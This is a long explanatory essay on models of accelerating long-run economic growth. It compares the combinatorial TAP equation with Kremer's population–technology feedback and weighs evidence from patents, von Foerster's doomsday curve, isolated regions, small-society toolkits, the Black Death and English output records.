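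The patent test is the more precise of the two. Sergi Valverde, a physicist and co-author of the book, took several million US patents filed between 1835 and 2010 and counted each one's descendants, meaning the patents that cite it, the patents that cite those, and so on. The counts followed a power law, as they did in the simulation by Steel and colleagues, and the slope for the patents was 1.30. A steeper slope means that patents with many descendants are rarer. ProSocial World reports that simulations of the TAP equation gave slopes between 1.10 and 1.35, depending on the parameters.

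This suggests that inventions descend from several earlier ones, but it can't be used to test whether invention speeds up. The family tree depends on the order in which items appear and which earlier items each one combines, not on the waits between them. P affects only the waits, so changing it would move the date of the industrial revolution but leave the tree unchanged.

If each new item has k parents chosen at random, a rough calculation gives a slope of about 1 + 1/k, as long as no family includes a large share of all items. The slope is then about 1.25 with four parents and 1.33 with three. We would therefore expect a slope of about 1.30 if a typical invention drew on three or four earlier ones, even if inventions arrived at a constant rate.

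Power laws are also common for other reasons. Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, showed that exponential growth produces them when we observe the growing things at random times. Patent citations are also an imperfect record of ancestry, since US Patent Office examiners add about 40 per cent of them, according to a study that Diamond cites.

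Complexity, which the book defines as the number of component parts, is a much looser test. By Diamond's account, Koppl and colleagues say that the data aren't good enough to test it systematically, and give the change from carriages to cars as an example. Diamond objects that a model that combines at most four things at a time can't produce anything with more than four parts. This seems wrong, because each of the four can itself be an assembly, such as an aeroplane's engine. His better objection is that electric cars have fewer moving parts than petrol ones, so complexity sometimes falls. Complexity could still rise overall despite many such exceptions, but almost any theory in which people build on earlier inventions would predict that rise.

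### Does the number of goods measure productivity?

The model describes the variety of goods. Testing that directly would be better, but, as ProSocial World acknowledges, nobody knows how many technologies existed at any past date. Tests therefore have to use output as a proxy for variety, which works only if the two are closely related.

*Technological Diversification* (Koren and Tenreyro) describes a family of growth models in which technical progress adds new kinds of inputs and so raises average productivity. For example, a workshop with a lathe, a drill and a press can make things that a workshop with three lathes cannot.

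But productivity can rise without any new good. Diamond's example is the assembly line, which let Henry Ford make far more cars, all alike. The assembly line could itself be counted as an item, since the TAP equation applies to ideas as well as objects, but M would then no longer be a count of goods and would be even harder to measure. Output can also rise with little new technology of any kind. Steel and colleagues mention Middle Eastern oil, which is produced by fairly simple methods and adds a great deal to output.

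Modern measures of economic complexity do more than count products. *Measuring Innovation Complexity*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, assesses how many capabilities a place has and whether it can combine them into rare and valuable outputs. Places that score highly have higher output per head. This supports a link between combining capabilities and being rich, but it only compares places today and gives no reason to think that doubling the number of goods doubles productivity.

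The numbers in the 2018 fit make that assumption look especially doubtful. The fit starts with M, the number of kinds of goods, at 50 or 88 in AD 1. If capital keeps pace, an 11- to 17-fold rise in output per head requires only a five- to sevenfold rise in M, so the model has a few hundred kinds of goods today. Steel and colleagues estimate that there are actually billions, and that even ancient Mesopotamia had thousands.

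The production function has no constant to convert goods into dollars, so the size of M depends on the currency unit, and the starting value of 50 isn't really a count of goods. If Koppl and colleagues had measured output and capital in cents, the same economy would have needed about 1,080 kinds of goods in AD 1. Adding a constant would fix this and allow a more realistic starting number.

It wouldn't fix the growth of M. On those estimates, variety has increased perhaps a millionfold since Mesopotamian times. If productivity rose only five- to sevenfold over that period, it would have to grow with roughly the eighth root of variety, so doubling the number of goods would raise productivity by about 9 per cent. An explosion in the number of goods would then have a much weaker effect on incomes.

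## How do population models explain the same curve?

The TAP equation includes the number of things that could be combined, but not the number of people available to combine them. In an older explanation of accelerating growth, population drives invention. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions. In a Malthusian economy, better technology then supports a larger population, which invents even more. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this feedback loop and tested the model on population estimates covering a million years.

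The loop works because any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Every farmer in the world can use the same plough design, even though each plough serves only one farmer at a time, and inventing the design takes no more work for a million users than for ten. A larger population therefore gets more ideas, and each person can benefit from all of them.

### Deriving hyperbolic growth

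Kremer begins with a production function that includes land. In the letters used earlier for the Malthusian economy, output is

Y = A · X^s · L^(1 − s)

where A is technology, X is land, L is population and s is land's share of output, which he puts at about a third at most. The amount of land is fixed, so we can set X to 1. Income per person is then

y = A / L^s

Holding income at its Malthusian level, ȳ, gives the population that technology can support:

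L = (A/ȳ)^(1/s)

If land's share is a third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises population by about 3 per cent.

Finally, each person is equally inventive however many others there are, and each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. The growth rate of A is therefore g·L, where g measures inventiveness per person. Population grows 1/s times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of L = (g/s) · L

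This is hyperbolic growth, with population inversely proportional to the time left before blow-up.

Population models explain the plateau without any special cause. In Kremer's data, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BC and 900 million in 1800. There were 225 times fewer people to have ideas in 10,000 BC, so technology should have improved 225 times more slowly than in 1800.

The assumption about inventions is the easiest to doubt, since new ideas may get harder to find. Kremer, following the economist Charles Jones, also considers the case where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage. If land's share is a third, doubling the population raises its growth rate by about 59 per cent instead of 100 per cent. Growth still accelerates, and the equation still reaches infinity in finite time.

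Kremer's model is about the population of the whole area within which ideas spread, not about individual countries. He notes that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but Belgians can use technology that people invented elsewhere. For the same reason, he argues, China and India don't contradict the model, although both had far more people than Britain and neither industrialised first.

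He also accepts that poor people may have less chance to invent, so crowding more people onto the same land could reduce the number of inventions. With land's share at a third, that would happen only if inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. The effect also matters less in the long run, when better technology lets the population grow without making anyone poorer.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

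In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve of this kind to world population more than thirty years before Kremer derived it. They reasoned from biology rather than economics. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills up. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and arrived at

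population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

The curve would be a hyperbola if the exponent were exactly 1. The formula's typical error was about 7 per cent, and it put the date at which population becomes infinite at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that this was von Foerster's birthday and that the date was a joke (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

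The paper is playful throughout. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that their readers' great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population constant by cutting the average family to slightly more than two children. The press focused on the predicted date, and two weeks later Science News published *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that von Foerster never expected the population explosion and was mainly interested in what would prevent it.

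On this curve, each doubling takes half the remaining time. (The paper prints 0.445, but its general formula gives 0.50.) Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The forecast did well for about three decades. In 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was larger than the curve predicted, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* After that the forecast failed badly. The formula gives about 131 billion people for the middle of 2025, when there were actually 8.2 billion. When the doomsday date arrived, there were about 8.3 billion, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses UN projections, puts growth for the year at 0.83 per cent.

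The growth rate had shown a problem with the formula much earlier. In 1960 the formula implied growth of about 1.5 per cent a year, but the real rate was about 2 per cent, so the population rose above the curve. The real rate then fell while the formula's rate kept rising, and the two crossed in the 1970s. The curve did not catch up with the population until the 1990s, so population totals alone did not make the forecast look wrong before then.

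Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Even if that is right, it shows only that successive estimates would have converged on a date, and nothing happened on that date.

### How the demographic transition broke the loop

World population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2 per cent a year and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026) in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. People were richer than ever and having fewer children; they had not run out of food or space. The UN's 2024 projections, summarised in IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, put the average at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, and show the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

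This breaks the loop. Technology can keep improving, but the number of people who might have ideas no longer rises with it.

Kremer had included such a break in the fuller version of his model. The short derivation above holds income fixed, so it can't produce an industrial revolution in the sense of sustained growth in income per head. In the fuller version, population takes time to respond to income, so income rises gradually as progress accelerates.

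But population can grow only so fast. Kremer assumes that its growth rate rises with income up to some level and falls beyond it. Once technology improves too quickly for even the fastest population growth to offset, income rises rapidly. When income passes the level at which birth rates begin to fall, slower population growth lets it rise faster still.

The takeoff in incomes and the demographic transition therefore both follow from the same acceleration. This is an advantage over the combinatorial account, which doesn't explain the transition. Still, Kremer assumes, rather than derives, that richer people have fewer children. He points to other economists' explanations that higher wages increase the income parents give up to raise children, particularly as women's pay rises relative to men's, and that parents spend more on educating each child.

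### Does population growth rise with population?

If the loop is real, population should have grown faster when there were more people. There should be no such relationship if technology improved independently of population. Kremer tested this on 37 successive periods between one million BC and 1990.

He found that each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.524 percentage points of annual population growth. Population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts. Excluding the data from before 200 BC hardly changed the result. The table applies this slope to a few dates in his data and to 2026.

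| Start of period | Population (millions) | Annual growth implied by the slope | Actual annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 2026 | 8,300 | 4.3% | 0.83% |

The match between 1500 and 1900 is impressive. The 92 per cent is less impressive, because growth rates before 1500 were so close to zero that even large proportional errors in that period barely affect it. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, the figure fell to 62 per cent, though the slope stayed about the same.

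Small errors in growth rates also add up over centuries. If the 170 million people alive in AD 1 had multiplied at the rates this slope implies, the population would have become infinite around 1124. The actual population in 1100 was 320 million. Kremer attributes the departures from his line to shocks such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, the second of which cut China's population from 115 million to 86 million. That is reasonable, but the model still predicts the general direction of the last two thousand years much better than the timing.

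Errors in the population estimates are a less obvious problem than they seem. If a historian's figure for some date is too low, growth after that date will look too fast, so random mistakes tend to hide the relationship rather than create it. Kremer also found a positive slope in three other sets of estimates. But Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that such estimates are not independent, because their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. Agreement among them is therefore weaker support than it looks. (The researcher Ben Garfinkel has a broader complaint about how little anyone knows of early growth rates.)

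Roodman also objects to Kremer's statistical method, which predicts growth over each period from the population at its start. The periods range from ten years to 700,000. In a long period the population changes, which changes its growth rate, and a plague near the beginning affects everything afterwards. An equation that is right for five-year steps therefore can't also be right for ten-year steps. Kremer says an earlier version of his paper allowed for uneven periods and gave similar results, but that version left out random shocks.

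Roodman, using a different method from Kremer's and data starting in 10,000 BC, finds that the growth rate rises roughly with the square root of population. Kremer's comparable estimate was an exponent of 1.03, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population. Growth still accelerates on Roodman's estimate, but population has to quadruple, rather than double, for the growth rate to double.

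Population may instead have risen alongside growth without causing it. Kremer concedes that some exponential functions of the date predict growth rates well enough to make population redundant in his regression. He replies that few economic variables grew that way, though the stock of technologies might be one.

Kremer has a better argument against the idea that technology accelerated by itself and population merely followed. For that idea to match the historical record, doubling the level of technology would have to make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold. The TAP equation, as Koppl and colleagues fitted it to world output, has the same eightfold response and so faces the same objection. The effect might have been this strong until recently and then stopped, but Kremer thinks that is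 unlikely now that systematic science has replaced so much tinkering.

### When rising seas separated the continents

A single world history can't show what would have happened with fewer people, so Kremer compared regions that were cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between them. From around 10,000 BC, the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island had almost no contact. If they began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more people and should have progressed faster.

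In 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the regions' technology levels ranked as predicted. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and the Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as boomerangs and spear-throwers. Flinders Island has about 680 square kilometres of land, and its last inhabitants had died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

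Kremer says that if population made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. He also used the model to predict population density in each region, choosing g/s to match the Old World's actual density.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
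| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts almost no population growth in Australia and Tasmania, but the Americas had more than six times as many people as it predicts. Kremer suggests several possible reasons, including that the starting population may have been larger than he assumed and that the Sahara separated much of Africa from the rest of the Old World.

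A bigger problem is that the fitted value of g/s is about six times the slope from Kremer's long-run regression. At that value, the Old World's population would have been growing by about 1.4 per cent a year in 1500 and would have reached infinity in the 1570s. Kremer calls the assumptions behind the exercise heroic, and the ranking is better evidence than the densities.

Even the ranking has other possible explanations. The odds of 1 in 24 apply if every order would be equally likely without an effect of population, but large landmasses also differ from small ones in other ways. They probably have more species that people can domesticate, and Ashraf and Galor traced the early start of farming in some regions to a greater number of such species. The geographer Jared Diamond, whom Kremer cites on Tasmania, attributes the island's simple technology to its small population. But as Roodman notes,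 Diamond also argues that Africa's north–south orientation created ecological barriers to the spread of innovations, which would make a continent's shape matter as well as its size.

Tasmania provides some evidence, independent of the ranking, that population size affects technology. Archaeologists know that its people once made bone tools and later lost the ability. In a small population, a skill can be lost when the few people who have it die. Kremer's basic model has no such losses, and he notes that adding them would allow small societies to stagnate or die out, much as a small stock of items can in the TAP equation.

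### Was an industrial revolution inevitable?

In Kremer's model, the takeoff eventually comes if the extra ideas from a larger population outweigh both the crowding of the land and any increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), Charles Jones asked how much of history this loop could explain. His model includes people's decisions about how many children to have, and his simulation starts in 25,000 BC. Roodman judges that the model went further than any other of its kind in matching historical data.

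Jones found that the simulation needed both the loop between people and ideas and better institutions, such as property rights that reward invention. The most important factor in the transition to modern growth was a rise in the share of output that went to inventors. If inventors earn more, more people spend their time inventing, so the number of ideas can rise faster than the population.

Nobody has records of that share over 25,000 years, so this is an inference from what the simulation needed. Still, it suggests that population and institutions are more compatible as explanations than they first appear. Population growth could have made some takeoff likely, while institutions strongly influenced when it happened.

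### Adding chance to the curve

Kremer's equation gives one path from each starting point. Roodman wanted to know how much history could have varied, so he built a model in which random shocks continually change the growth rate and affect everything that follows. He modeled total world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, rather than population, because he considered output a better guide to the capacity to innovate.

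In the fitted model, each doubling of output multiplies its growth rate by about 1.46, so growth accelerates less sharply than on a hyperbola, as AI Impacts also found. But the output figures are not really separate evidence from the population figures, because Roodman had no income estimates for most early dates and filled the gaps by assuming that income per head rose with population.

Chance greatly affects when the takeoff happens. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account, shows twenty simulated histories, all starting from the real output of 10,000 BC. In one, output explodes by 3000 BC, and in some it still hasn't by AD 5000. The median date is 1527. Someone who accepted this model would have little reason to look for a special cause of a takeoff around 1800 rather than, say, 1200 or 2500.

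But the model does not fit the industrial revolution very well. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the preceding growth too. One such result among the 14 dates he tested would be unremarkable, but if the model were right, any three given dates would all exceed the 90th percentile only once in a thousand times. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past.

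When he extended the data back to one million BC, the fitted model gave only about a 2 per cent chance that growth would ever take off. He suggests that humanity may have been very lucky, in which case only the lucky histories would include people able to write about them. Alternatively, the model may leave out too much, since it applies the same equation before and after people developed language. The second explanation seems more likely, given how speculative the earliest figures are.

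By contrast, output was low compared with the simulations at all four dates Roodman tested from 1990 onwards, because growth had been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. When he fitted it to population instead, the median was 2175, presumably because the population data include the fall in birth rates.

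His model has only one variable, so it can't represent a world in which output keeps growing while population growth slows. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that adding the demographic transition lets growth theory explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years. On this view, growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer produced extra people to have ideas, and it could accelerate again if extra output produced something else that could have ideas, such as AI.

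## What separates the two kinds of model, and can data tell them apart?

The TAP equation and Kremer's model attribute the acceleration of growth to different causes, but their mathematics is almost the same. To tell them apart, we need evidence from cases where the number of people and the stock of technologies changed separately.

### The same equation from different assumptions

Suppose that people can only combine pairs. M items form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to M²/2 when M is large. If pairs succeed at a fixed rate, the stock grows by

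dM/dt = c · M²

where dM/dt is the number of new items per year and c is a constant. Dividing by M gives a percentage growth rate of c · M. This is hyperbolic growth, and it is the equation that Kremer derived for population, with items in place of people.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* applies the pairs equation directly to world population, treating each pair of people as a possible couple. This is an odd account of human reproduction, because it implies that people have twice as many children each in a world of 8 billion as in a world of 4 billion. But its curve has the same form as Kremer's, so a good fit can't show whether couples, inventors or pairs of tools produced the growth.

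If people can combine up to four things, the yearly increase in the stock, M, soon becomes proportional to M⁴, as it is in the 2018 fit to world output. In Kremer's model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population is proportional to the cube of technology if land's share of output is a third. The yearly increase in technology is then also proportional to its fourth power. Technology therefore follows the same path in both models, although the acceleration comes from four-way combinations in one and from population growth in the other.

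We can't infer the size of the groups from data on output either. A model that combined only pairs would give exactly the same curve for output per head as the 2018 fit if output per head were proportional to the square root of M, rather than to M^1.5. To choose between them, we would need to know how much variety adds to productivity.

If groups can be of any size and all are equally likely to succeed, the stock M grows at a rate proportional to 2^M. Its blow-up is then only logarithmic, with M rising by one each time the time left halves. Between 1,000 years and one year before the blow-up, the stock gains about ten items, whereas population on Kremer's hyperbola would grow a thousandfold. These two paths would be easy to tell apart in data, but equal success rates are implausible. In the earlier example, where each extra group member makes success a hundred times less likely, halving the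 time left takes about 70 new items once the stock is large.

### How much time is left

For growth proportional to M^k, where k is greater than 1, the time needed to add a small amount dM is dM/(c · M^k). Adding up these times from the present stock to infinity gives

time left = 1 / ((k − 1) · c · M^(k − 1))

Two useful formulas follow. If the stock multiplies by x, the share of the time that remains is

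x^−(k − 1)

One doubling therefore leaves half of the time when k = 2 and an eighth when k = 4.

The second formula uses the current growth rate, g, which is dM/dt divided by M, or c · M^(k − 1). That expression already appears in the first equation, so

time left = 1 / ((k − 1) · g)

A stock growing by 1 per cent a year has 100 years left if k = 2, but only 33 if k = 4.

| What people can combine | Growth proportional to | Share of time left after a doubling | Years left at 1% growth |
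|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | M² | 1/2 | 100 |
| Up to three items | M³ | 1/4 | 50 |
| Up to four items | M⁴ | 1/8 | 33 |
| Any number, all equally likely to succeed | 2^M | 1/2^M | 144/M |

The first three rows assume that the largest groups already produce nearly everything new. In the worked example, the stock of 10 items also grew by 1 per cent per step but had 242 steps left, because most new items were modifications of a single item.

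The second formula also shows that two published curves were too steep by the end of their data. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* fits a hyperbola to world population with k = 2 and a blow-up 64 years after 2020. This implies growth of 1.6 per cent a year in 2020, when the actual rate was about 1 per cent. The paper's curve for world output has k = 1.5 and a blow-up 27.7 years after 2018, which implies growth of 7.2 per cent a year in 2018, when the actual rate was about 3 per cent. The paper gives the model's figure as about 3.6 per cent and calls this a good match, but its solution for output omits a factor of 2 that the general formula in its appendix includes.

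A blow-up also depends on treating time as continuous. If the stock changes only once a year, each increase is finite, so the stock remains finite even after the date when the continuous equation says it becomes infinite. The formulas give roughly how long the equation can hold before growth becomes impossibly fast.

### Where the predictions differ

If half the people in the world died, but every kind of tool survived along with the knowledge of how to make it, the basic TAP equation would predict the same number of inventions next year, because it has no term for the number of inventors. Kremer's model would predict half as many.

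If two societies with the same tools lose contact, the TAP equation predicts that they will progress equally whatever their sizes, while Kremer's model predicts that the larger one will pull ahead. Among the regions that rising seas cut off, the larger ones progressed further, which favours Kremer's model, though the regions also differed in other ways.

Renewed contact between separated societies is a better test of the combinatorial model. A single traveller who knows another society's tools hardly changes the size of the population, but makes it possible to combine each foreign tool with each local one. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) cites an experiment in which groups that built up knowledge separately and then pooled it found useful combinations that groups in constant contact never found. Population size alone can't easily explain this result.

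The fall in birth rates is a much larger-scale test. Under the basic TAP equation, it should not have affected growth, yet growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating. This is evidence against the equation, unless extra variety does little to raise incomes.

### Do larger populations have more tools?

Anthropologists have looked for an effect of population size on the toolkits of small societies. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared fishing equipment on Pacific islands around the time of early European contact, and found simpler equipment on islands with fewer people. Collard and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent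 of the variation in their total number of parts, with all variables on logarithmic scales. The risk of food shortages, the main rival explanation, added no explanatory power.

Other results conflict with this. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, found eight studies that had tested population against at least one other explanation. Only two supported an effect of population, and in four of the others, the risk of food shortages was the only factor that mattered. The results seem to depend on how people got their food. According to *Tool use as adaptation*, risk best explains the toolkits of North American hunter-gatherers, while population matters more among food producers.

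Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the relevant number is how many people share knowledge. A census of one group is a poor measure of that if its members are in regular contact with their neighbours, as people on continents often are, so islands are a fairer test. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory hard to test where nobody has measured contact. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, disputes even the result from Oceania.

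Even a strong correlation between population and tools wouldn't tell the two kinds of model apart. Koppl and colleagues accept the Malthusian link from better tools to more people, so their account also predicts that societies with more tools will have more people, even if those people do nothing to speed up invention. Pacific islands avoid some of this problem, because an island's size limits its population whatever tools people have. The two supportive studies also didn't take specialisation into account. A large society can have full-time carpenters and blacksmiths, who master complicated tools because they don't have to learn everything else.

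Experimenters can set the size of a group themselves, so they know that skill did not determine group size. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. But Fay and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with paper planes. Participants learned from the planes of one, two or four earlier makers, and flight distances improved over the generations only when they learned from one maker. The others had better planes available to copy, but may have had too much to remember. These experiments mostly test how well people learn existing skills, whereas Kremer's claim is that more people produce more new ideas.

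### Do small groups lose techniques?

Henrich proposed in 2004 that small groups lose difficult skills because they have too few exceptional learners. Copies are usually worse than the original, but occasionally someone surpasses the teacher, and this is likelier in a large group. As Henrich and colleagues restate the model, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

p · [b · (0.577 + ln N) − a]

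where N is the number of people who learn from one another, a is the skill typically lost in copying, b measures how much copies vary, and p is how often learners copy the most skilled person rather than a parent. Skill declines if N is below a certain threshold.

Vaesen and colleagues object that the effect disappears if people learn only from their parents, which is how most learning happens in small societies. It does disappear if they learn only from their parents (p = 0), but p multiplies the whole expression, so the threshold is the same for any value above zero. Learning mostly from parents would slow the decline but not prevent it.

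Even if Henrich is right, the effect is much weaker than the one Kremer's model requires. Henrich has skill depend on the logarithm of population, so going from 100 people to 200 helps exactly as much as going from 100 million to 200 million, whereas in Kremer's model each doubling of population doubles the growth rate of technology.

Tasmania, the standard example of such losses, is also less convincing than it seems. Vaesen and his co-authors say bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, probably about 4,000 years ago. Tasmanians made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all more difficult. A shortage of skilled teachers does not easily explain why they would stop making only the easiest of these things. Henrich and his co-authors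 leave the details to a separate paper and say that little in the theory depends on this one case.

### What the Black Death can and can't show

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 comes close to the thought experiment in which people die and tools survive. It killed about 40 per cent of Europeans and left buildings, equipment and livestock intact, according to *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020). Death rates varied between cities largely by chance. For example, about 80 per cent of people died in Trento and 45 per cent in nearby Verona.

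England has the best records of what followed. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from wages and population. A higher wage at the same population means productivity has improved. The population halved between 1300 and 1450, then recovered, and by 1630 both population and wages were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. The paper estimates that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1590.

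The lack of growth in a period with so few people does little to support Kremer, because productivity wasn't growing before the plague either, and it was still flat in the sixteenth century as the population recovered. The plague's expected effect on technology is also too small to detect. If technology normally improved by 5 per cent a century, which is DeLong's figure for the world before 1500, and the plague halved that rate for 150 years, technology would have ended up less than 4 per cent below where it would otherwise have been. Bouscasse and colleagues can't even distinguish Kremer's slow growth between 1200 and 1500 from none, and their results are compatible with either kind of model.

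The plague affected incomes and trade as well as the number of inventors. Survivors in England and northern Italy became richer, which may have given them more chance to experiment. In Spain, income per head fell, although each person had more land. Jedwab and colleagues report one explanation, that Spain already had too few people, so losing more damaged trade and specialisation. Population can therefore affect productivity through the size of markets, without changing the rate of invention.

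### Models with both people and combinations

The two explanations are compatible. Combinations could determine what there is to find, and the number of people how quickly anyone finds it.

When people can try every combination, growth depends on the number of items, as in the TAP equation. When there are too many to try, extra combinations make little difference and growth depends on the number of people, as in Kremer's model. If there were 1,000 kinds of item and each of the 170 million people alive in AD 1 tried one new combination a year, they could try every pair in roughly a day, but trying every group of four would take about 240 years. With 10,000 kinds of item, the groups of four would take about 2.4 million years. Real inventors don't choose at random, so they would do better, but if useful inventions often need four ingredients, the number of people starts to limit growth quite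 early.

*Reaction Diffusion TAP* (Andrecut, 2023) makes combination depend on a resource, such as skilled people or energy, that has its own growth rate and is used up by innovation. In the simulations, a resource growth rate of 0.2 produced a long plateau and then a takeoff. At 0.1, innovation repeatedly outgrew the resource and fell back, and at 0.075 it collapsed. Innovation may use up energy in this way, but it doesn't use up skilled people, who can keep having ideas. The model also caps the number of items, so it can produce a takeoff but not unlimited growth.

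Creanza and colleagues include people explicitly in their model. Everyone has the same small chance of making a major invention, which brings a few related tools with it and can combine with every other major invention. Tools disappear more slowly in larger populations, because more people know how to make them. Doubling the population therefore doubles both the rate of major inventions and how long each one lasts, so the population has four times as many at any moment, and these form about sixteen times as many pairs. In one simulation, a population of 50 had about 40,000 tools, while two separate populations of 25 had about 8,000 between them. These numbers are large partly because the simulation treats every combination as useful.

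In this model, the number of tools levels off instead of exploding if the population is constant. But only major inventions can combine, so a combined tool can't become part of another combination, the way an engine became part of the aeroplane. The model therefore leaves out the step that makes the TAP equation explode, which makes the levelling off weaker evidence against that equation than it seems.

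Growth can continue without levelling off when some combinations increase the food supply and let the population expand by 10 to 20 per cent. More people then invent more tools and meet other groups more often, which produces more combinations, some of which increase the food supply further. This adds combination to Kremer's feedback loop between population and technology.

The model also predicts a pattern that neither explanation predicts alone. When a rare migrant arrives, the number of tools should jump as people combine the new ideas with their own, then slowly decline because the population is still too small to keep them all. Creanza and her co-authors suggest that this may be why shell beads and engraved ochre appeared in Africa's Middle Stone Age and then disappeared. But there are so few sites from that period that some of the disappearances may just be gaps in the record.

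## Was the industrial revolution a sudden break after stagnation?

Combinatorial and population models are both attempts to explain a long plateau that ended in a takeoff around 1800. If growth began centuries earlier or picked up slowly, the models would have to account for a different pattern. The evidence is good for England, fair for a few other European countries and poor for the rest of the world.

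### Where the early figures come from

Nobody measured world output before modern times. Maddison's series starts in AD 1 and has large gaps before 1500, as Nielsen (2015) notes in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*. DeLong's goes back to one million BC, but he estimated early incomes from population growth, assuming that populations grow faster when people are richer. Hanson (1998) adds in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that DeLong's population figures before 10,000 BC were forty-year-old speculations from a single source.

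DeLong's series was built from nearly constant early incomes, so it can't show that incomes were flat. It also can't give population models much independent support. AI Impacts used this series when it found that growth sped up as the world economy got larger, so for early dates that finding mostly reflects population.

The population figures are often guesses too. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent.

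Maddison took $400 a year (in 1990 dollars) as the lowest average income a society could plausibly have. Koppl and colleagues use a range of $450 to $700 for the pre-industrial world, which starts just above that minimum. In England, where records allow historians to estimate output directly, income per head was about $800 before the Black Death, and Italy and Spain were richer. The plateau was therefore higher in some places than in others, though Europe may have been unusually rich.

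### What England produced

In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) estimated output for England up to 1700 and for Great Britain after that. For farming, they multiplied the area under each crop by its yield. They took these figures from the accounts of medieval manors up to 1492, from inventories of dead farmers' property between 1553 and 1720, and from farm account books after that. They had no such records for 1492 to 1553, so they inferred farm output from prices and wages.

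The estimates for industry are based on records such as wool exports, duty paid on tin, and the number of blast furnaces in use. The estimates for services are weaker because they rest on the assumption that housing and domestic service grew as fast as population.

Income per head is estimated to have doubled between 1270 and 1700, so the economy was not stagnant before the industrial revolution. The table shows growth rates for selected periods, taken from Broadberry (2022) in *British Economic Growth and Development*.

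| Period | Income per head (% a year) | Population (% a year) | Total output (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1350s–1400s | 0.76 | −1.06 | −0.30 |
| 1650s–1700 | 0.82 | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| 1270s–1700 as a whole | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.44 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
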